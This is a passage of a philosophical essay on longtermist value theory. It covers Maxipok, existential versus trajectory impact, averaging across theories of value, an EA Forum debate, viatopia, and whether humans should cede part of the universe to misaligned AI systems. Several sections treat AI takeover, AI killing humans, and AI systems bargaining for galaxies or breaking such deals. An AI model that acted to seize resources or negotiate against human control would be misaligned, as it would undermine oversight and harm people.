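But some selfish wants never level off. A person might want to collect galaxies, or to live for as long as physics allows. If many people each want to be the richest, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Others might spend their surplus on ever more temples for a mistaken religion. A dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. These replies from MacAskill and Assadi show that convergence is far from certain, though they don't show how often it would fail.

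Bostrom's defence has a further problem if humans split the universe equally with AI systems. Humans might gradually find the best use for their half, but the AI systems might not adopt it. If the AI half produced nothing of value, the future's value would stay at 0.5 on a linear view, however long humans reflected.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that when territory is divided between groups that use it as well as possible and groups that waste it, the total can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on how much each group holds. This is true even if the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than ordinary ones. The division could also last, because star systems may be easier to defend than to attack. An attacker would have to hit precise targets across light years, while defenders could shelter behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted.

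Dividing territory among very many groups could make the total predictable again. Suppose 10,000 independent groups hold equal territories, and each has a 5% chance of using its territory as well as possible and otherwise produces nothing of value. The total would almost always be close to 0.05, so nearly all futures that avoided extinction would have about the same value. Even then, improving the futures in which humanity survives would matter as well as preventing extinction. If humanity had an 80% chance of surviving, raising each group's chance from 5% to 6% would add 0.008 to the expected value, while reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add 0.0005.

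A defender of Maxipok could make the weaker claim that most permanent mistakes destroy at least 90% of the future's value and so count as existential catastrophes. On a linear view, future 3 loses that much if the AI systems produce nothing of value, but future 2 does not. Maxipok is therefore least reliable when humans might keep a large share but not all of the universe.

### Saving the future and improving it

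An action can make catastrophe less likely, or it can make the future better if no catastrophe occurs. MacAskill and Assadi separate these effects by comparing an action x with a baseline b, in which someone wastes the time or money they could have used. P_x and P_b are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe under x and b, and K_x and K_b are the expected values of the future if there is no catastrophe. With catastrophe worth 0, the benefit of x is

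P_x K_x − P_b K_b = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The term (P_x − P_b)K_b is the existential impact, the value of changing the chance of catastrophe. The term P_x(K_x − K_b) is the trajectory impact, the value of changing what happens if catastrophe is avoided.

The formula explains what goes wrong with the world government described earlier, which removes a 1% risk of extinction at the cost of 5% of later value. Let K_b be 1. Then P_b is 0.99, P_x is 1 and K_x is 0.95:

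- existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

The government makes the future worse by 0.04 on balance, but someone following Maxipok would still choose it because the rule counts only the reduction in existential risk. Its benefits would equal its harms if the risk it removed were 5%.

The example assumes a 5% loss of value. A treaty that removed the same 1% risk but took 5% of the galaxies from humans would be harder to judge. On a linear view, it would also do 0.04 of net harm if the lost galaxies produced nothing of value. If value has a cap and a tenth of the universe were enough to get halfway there, losing 5% of the galaxies would reduce value by only about 0.005, and the treaty would be worth signing. If one star system were enough to get halfway, the loss would be negligible and the treaty would gain almost the full 0.01.

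The split depends on the label. Policy A, which replaces extinction with a half share, adds 0.05 whatever we call the result. But if future 2 is a catastrophe, that gain appears in neither term, because the formula assumes all catastrophes are worth 0. To avoid this, one has to add a term for improvements within the catastrophe category, or stop dividing futures into categories and compare expected values directly.

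MacAskill and Assadi point out that even if only catastrophe had lasting effects, this would support a different rule from Maxipok. If the effects of even global dictatorships eventually fade and only extinction is permanent, people should maximise the chance that a civilisation descended from ours survives. AI systems that killed everyone could carry on such a civilisation, so work on alignment would matter much less.

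They also doubt that everything else would fade. They think values, institutions or the division of resources are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves exactly and checking their goals against stored backups. If this is right, it matters what the constitution contains and who holds which galaxies when it takes effect.

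### When the theories disagree

Anyone unsure which theory of value is right has to weigh several at once. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the difficulty with three utilitarian views, each given an invented probability of one third.

| Future | No limits on value | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
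| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The simplest method is to average across each row. Common-sense utopia then has a value of

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.533

Moorhouse and MacAskill give 54%, though their own table yields about 53%. The difference doesn't affect their argument.

They then compare two options. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If eutopia is the best feasible future and dystopia is the worst, the options score as follows.

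| Option | No limits on value | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Upside-focused | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999.3 | −332.7 |

The safety-focused option is much better, and the upside-focused one is far worse than extinction. But nearly all of the difference comes from one number, the −10,000. Someone otherwise certain that value has no limits would still have to choose safety if they gave the third view a probability above about one in 1,800.

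Averaging also assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views, which none of them implies. A theory of value can determine the relative sizes of its own gaps, but multiplying all its numbers by ten would leave its rankings unchanged.

Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore try matching the theories in pairs. Suffering seems to count the same on the view with no limits and the view with a limit only on good, since it counts in full on both. If the worst feasible future is −10,000 on both, the best is 10,000 on the view with no limits, and common-sense utopia is worth 1. Good futures seem to count the same on the two views with a limit on good, so the best one stays at 1 on both. The average score is then about 167 for the safety-focused option and 1,667 for the upside-focused one, which reverses the ranking. If the other two views were equally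 likely, anyone who gave the view with no limits more than about an 8% chance would have to choose the upside-focused option.

Another method treats an improvement of one standard deviation over the mean outcome as equally important on every view. This stops any view from dominating merely because the values it assigns are more spread out. Using this method, Moorhouse and MacAskill find that the two options are nearly equal, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

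Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the simple average because it makes the weight of a theory depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. With the best feasible future fixed at 1, that discovery would have cut the weight of a view without limits to less than a billionth of what it had been in decisions about benefits of a known size. It is hard to see why a bigger universe should make such a view less important. But matching in pairs gives great influence to whichever theory implies the highest stakes, which is close to the fanaticism that makes many people doubt linear views. They draw no firm conclusion about which method is right.

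The choice of scale matters much more for a small human share than for a large one. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that value is linear in resources or that it is capped so low that one galaxy achieves almost all of it. Suppose also that the AI systems produce nothing of value. A settlement would guarantee future 2 or future 3, and the alternative is to gamble on future 1, with extinction if the gamble fails. The table shows how high the chance of future 1 must be for the gamble to be better.

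| Guaranteed settlement | Best future equally valuable on both views | Best future 10,000 times as valuable on the linear view |
|---|---|---|
| Future 2 (half of the universe) | 75% | 50% |
| Future 3 (one galaxy) | 50% | 0.01% |

If the offer is a half share, the scale matters only when the chance of winning everything is between 50% and 75%. If the offer is one galaxy, the scale matters at any chance between 0.01% and 50%, a range that probably includes most estimates anyone would defend.

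### The debate week

In March 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum spent a week debating whether extra effort should go into preventing our extinction or into improving the futures in which we survive. They voted on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The organisers mentioned the debate in *EA Forum update (June 2025)* (2025) but gave no overall result, so the arguments are more informative than the vote.

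*Announcing* defined "our" extinction as the end of intelligent life that originated on Earth. If conscious AI systems killed every human and then lived good lives, that would count as survival. Future 6 could therefore fall on the "survival" side, and people who wanted to prevent an AI takeover could end up voting against prioritizing extinction prevention. One participant thought a takeover had perhaps a one-in-three chance of killing nearly all humans within a century, and wasn't sure which side the other two-thirds of cases belonged on.

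The same participant tentatively ranked an enlightened human society with widely shared power first, followed by one about as democratic as today's, and then a human dictatorship. Next was human extinction that spared other primates, which might evolve intelligence within 10 to 100 million years. The destruction of all life on Earth ranked below that, and a misaligned AI takeover ranked lower still, even if the AI systems kept most people alive. The participant gave aliens about a 50% chance of settling most of the galaxies if Earth's civilisation disappeared, and expected them to have better values than the AI systems. On this ranking, the comfort of the people in future 3 doesn't make up for what the AI systems would do with everything else.

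Other participants doubted that the question could guide anyone's work. One compared an AI takeover to a serious car crash, which is worth avoiding because it might kill you or leave you worse off if you live. The same precautions reduce both risks. jackva also saw few projects that would predictably serve one goal and not the other, and worried that publicly weighing extinction against other losses would alienate potential allies. A contributor to EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* said people kept asking what anyone could do to make the future better.

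MacAskill and Assadi suggest that governments could temporarily ban claims to resources in space, or write treaties on space and digital minds that lapse unless the parties renew them. Governments could also prevent any one country or company from dominating advanced AI. MacAskill and Assadi want altruists to work on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. On a linear view, a treaty that moved 0.2% of the universe from wasteful to excellent use would qualify if the expected value of the future were below 1. The treaty would affect 40 million galaxies, but under Maxipok it would matter only if it also changed the chance of catastrophe.

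### Aiming for a good position

If nobody knows which futures are best, it may be wiser to aim for a society that can find out. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill calls such a society a viatopia, meaning an intermediate state on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that a good education will help. Similarly, people with different ideals might all want scientific knowledge, material abundance, protection from war and a low risk of catastrophe. They might also want to keep many futures possible and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win.

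MacAskill contrasts this with designing and building a utopia, which has gone badly in the past, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks the second approach is too narrow for the arrival of superintelligence, when people will have to decide whether to speed up and cure diseases or slow down and become wiser.

A viatopia must have an expected value of at least 50% of a guaranteed best feasible future. A society with a 60% chance of future 1 and a 40% chance of extinction has an expected value of 0.6, so it qualifies despite the high risk of disaster. A society that has permanently settled for future 2 just qualifies, at exactly 0.5 on a linear view, but only if humans use their half perfectly or the AI half makes up the difference. With a low cap on value, even common-sense utopia could qualify.

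The idea of viatopia postpones disagreements about value but doesn't remove them. To know whether a society has reached a viatopia, someone has to estimate how good its likely futures are. The aims can also conflict. MacAskill wants a viatopia to be stable and to keep options open, but a treaty that divides the universe may achieve stability by making the division irreversible.

One reader objected to the word "we" in the essay, arguing that most people are unable or unwilling to discuss where humanity should go, so expecting a useful consensus is itself utopian. This objection partly applies to a worldwide debate about the good life, but it applies less to rules that delay permanent decisions, since people can agree to wait without agreeing on where to go. Another reader asked whether humanity should ever leave a viatopia, because a civilisation that finally commits to a grand vision may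 be wrong about it. A third asked whether an aligned superintelligence would answer these questions better than people. It probably would answer some of them better, but only after people had decided what to align it with and how far to trust its answers.

### Should humans offer AI systems a share?

Humans could try to avoid a conflict with misaligned AI systems by offering them part of the universe. Let t be the share that humans offer, and let q be the probability that humans would end up with everything if they made no offer. Otherwise, the AI systems would take everything. As before, h and a are the value per unit of resources on each side. If conflict would also lower the value of the future by d, then on a linear view the offer improves the expected value by

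(1 − t − q) × (h − a) + d

If humans would use resources better than the AI systems, they should be willing to offer the AI systems a share whenever the share humans keep exceeds their chance of winning everything in a conflict. With an 80% chance of winning, they could give up to 20% even if conflict did no other damage. If the AI systems would use resources better, the comparison reverses, and humans who cared only about total value would want to give more.

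The AI systems have to accept too. A system whose goals are also linear would want at least 20%, since that is its own chance of taking everything. If the two sides agree on the odds, all they have to bargain over is what a conflict would destroy. They have much more room for a deal if either side values additional resources less as it gets more. Forethought mentions a related idea, the engineer Eric Drexler's "Paretopia". Drexler argues that AI could create such abundance that most people should care more about securing it than about increasing their own share. His argument is about people, and it extends to AI systems only if they too would be satisfied with a limited amount.

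The share of resources humans should insist on keeping depends heavily on the theory of value. The table assumes that humans have an 80% chance of winning everything, that they go extinct if they lose, and that AI systems produce nothing of value.

| Theory of value | Smallest share worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Linear | 80% of the universe |
| A tenth of the universe gets halfway to the cap | 27% of the universe |
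| One galaxy gets halfway to the cap | 4 galaxies |
| One star system gets halfway to the cap | 4 star systems |

People who hold the last of these views would easily reach a deal, but they would be weak negotiators. AI systems that knew humans would settle for four star systems would have little reason to offer five.

Any deal also has to last. Suppose humans have a 50% chance of winning everything and offer the AI systems 20%. On a linear view, the deal is worth making only if there is less than a 37.5% chance that the systems later take the human share as well. Carlsmith's doubt that such compromises would last is a serious objection, though it weakens if star systems are easy to defend. The same doubt is a reason to negotiate early, while humans still have something to bargain with and can check whether the systems keep smaller promises.

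On a person-affecting view, humans should offer almost everything if that makes the people now alive safer, since one galaxy is more than enough for them. Someone who cares about the survival of the species would be nearly as generous, but would want a share that is hard to attack. Someone who cares about human values for their own sake would bargain much as a linear theorist does, because every galaxy run on other values is a loss.

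On a suffering-focused view, the terms of a settlement matter more than the size of humanity's share. Humans should, on this view, give up many galaxies in exchange for a reliable ban on creating minds that suffer, and should accept the same ban in their own territory. The same conclusion follows if the total value of good things and the total disvalue of bad things are each capped at a low level, because one star system's worth of suffering could then cancel half the value of everything humans achieve.

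On a rights-based view, if AI systems have moral claims of their own, humans may owe them a share whether or not those systems threaten anyone. An offer meant only to prevent war would give the most to the systems most able to start one, and could leave nothing for harmless systems with equally good claims.
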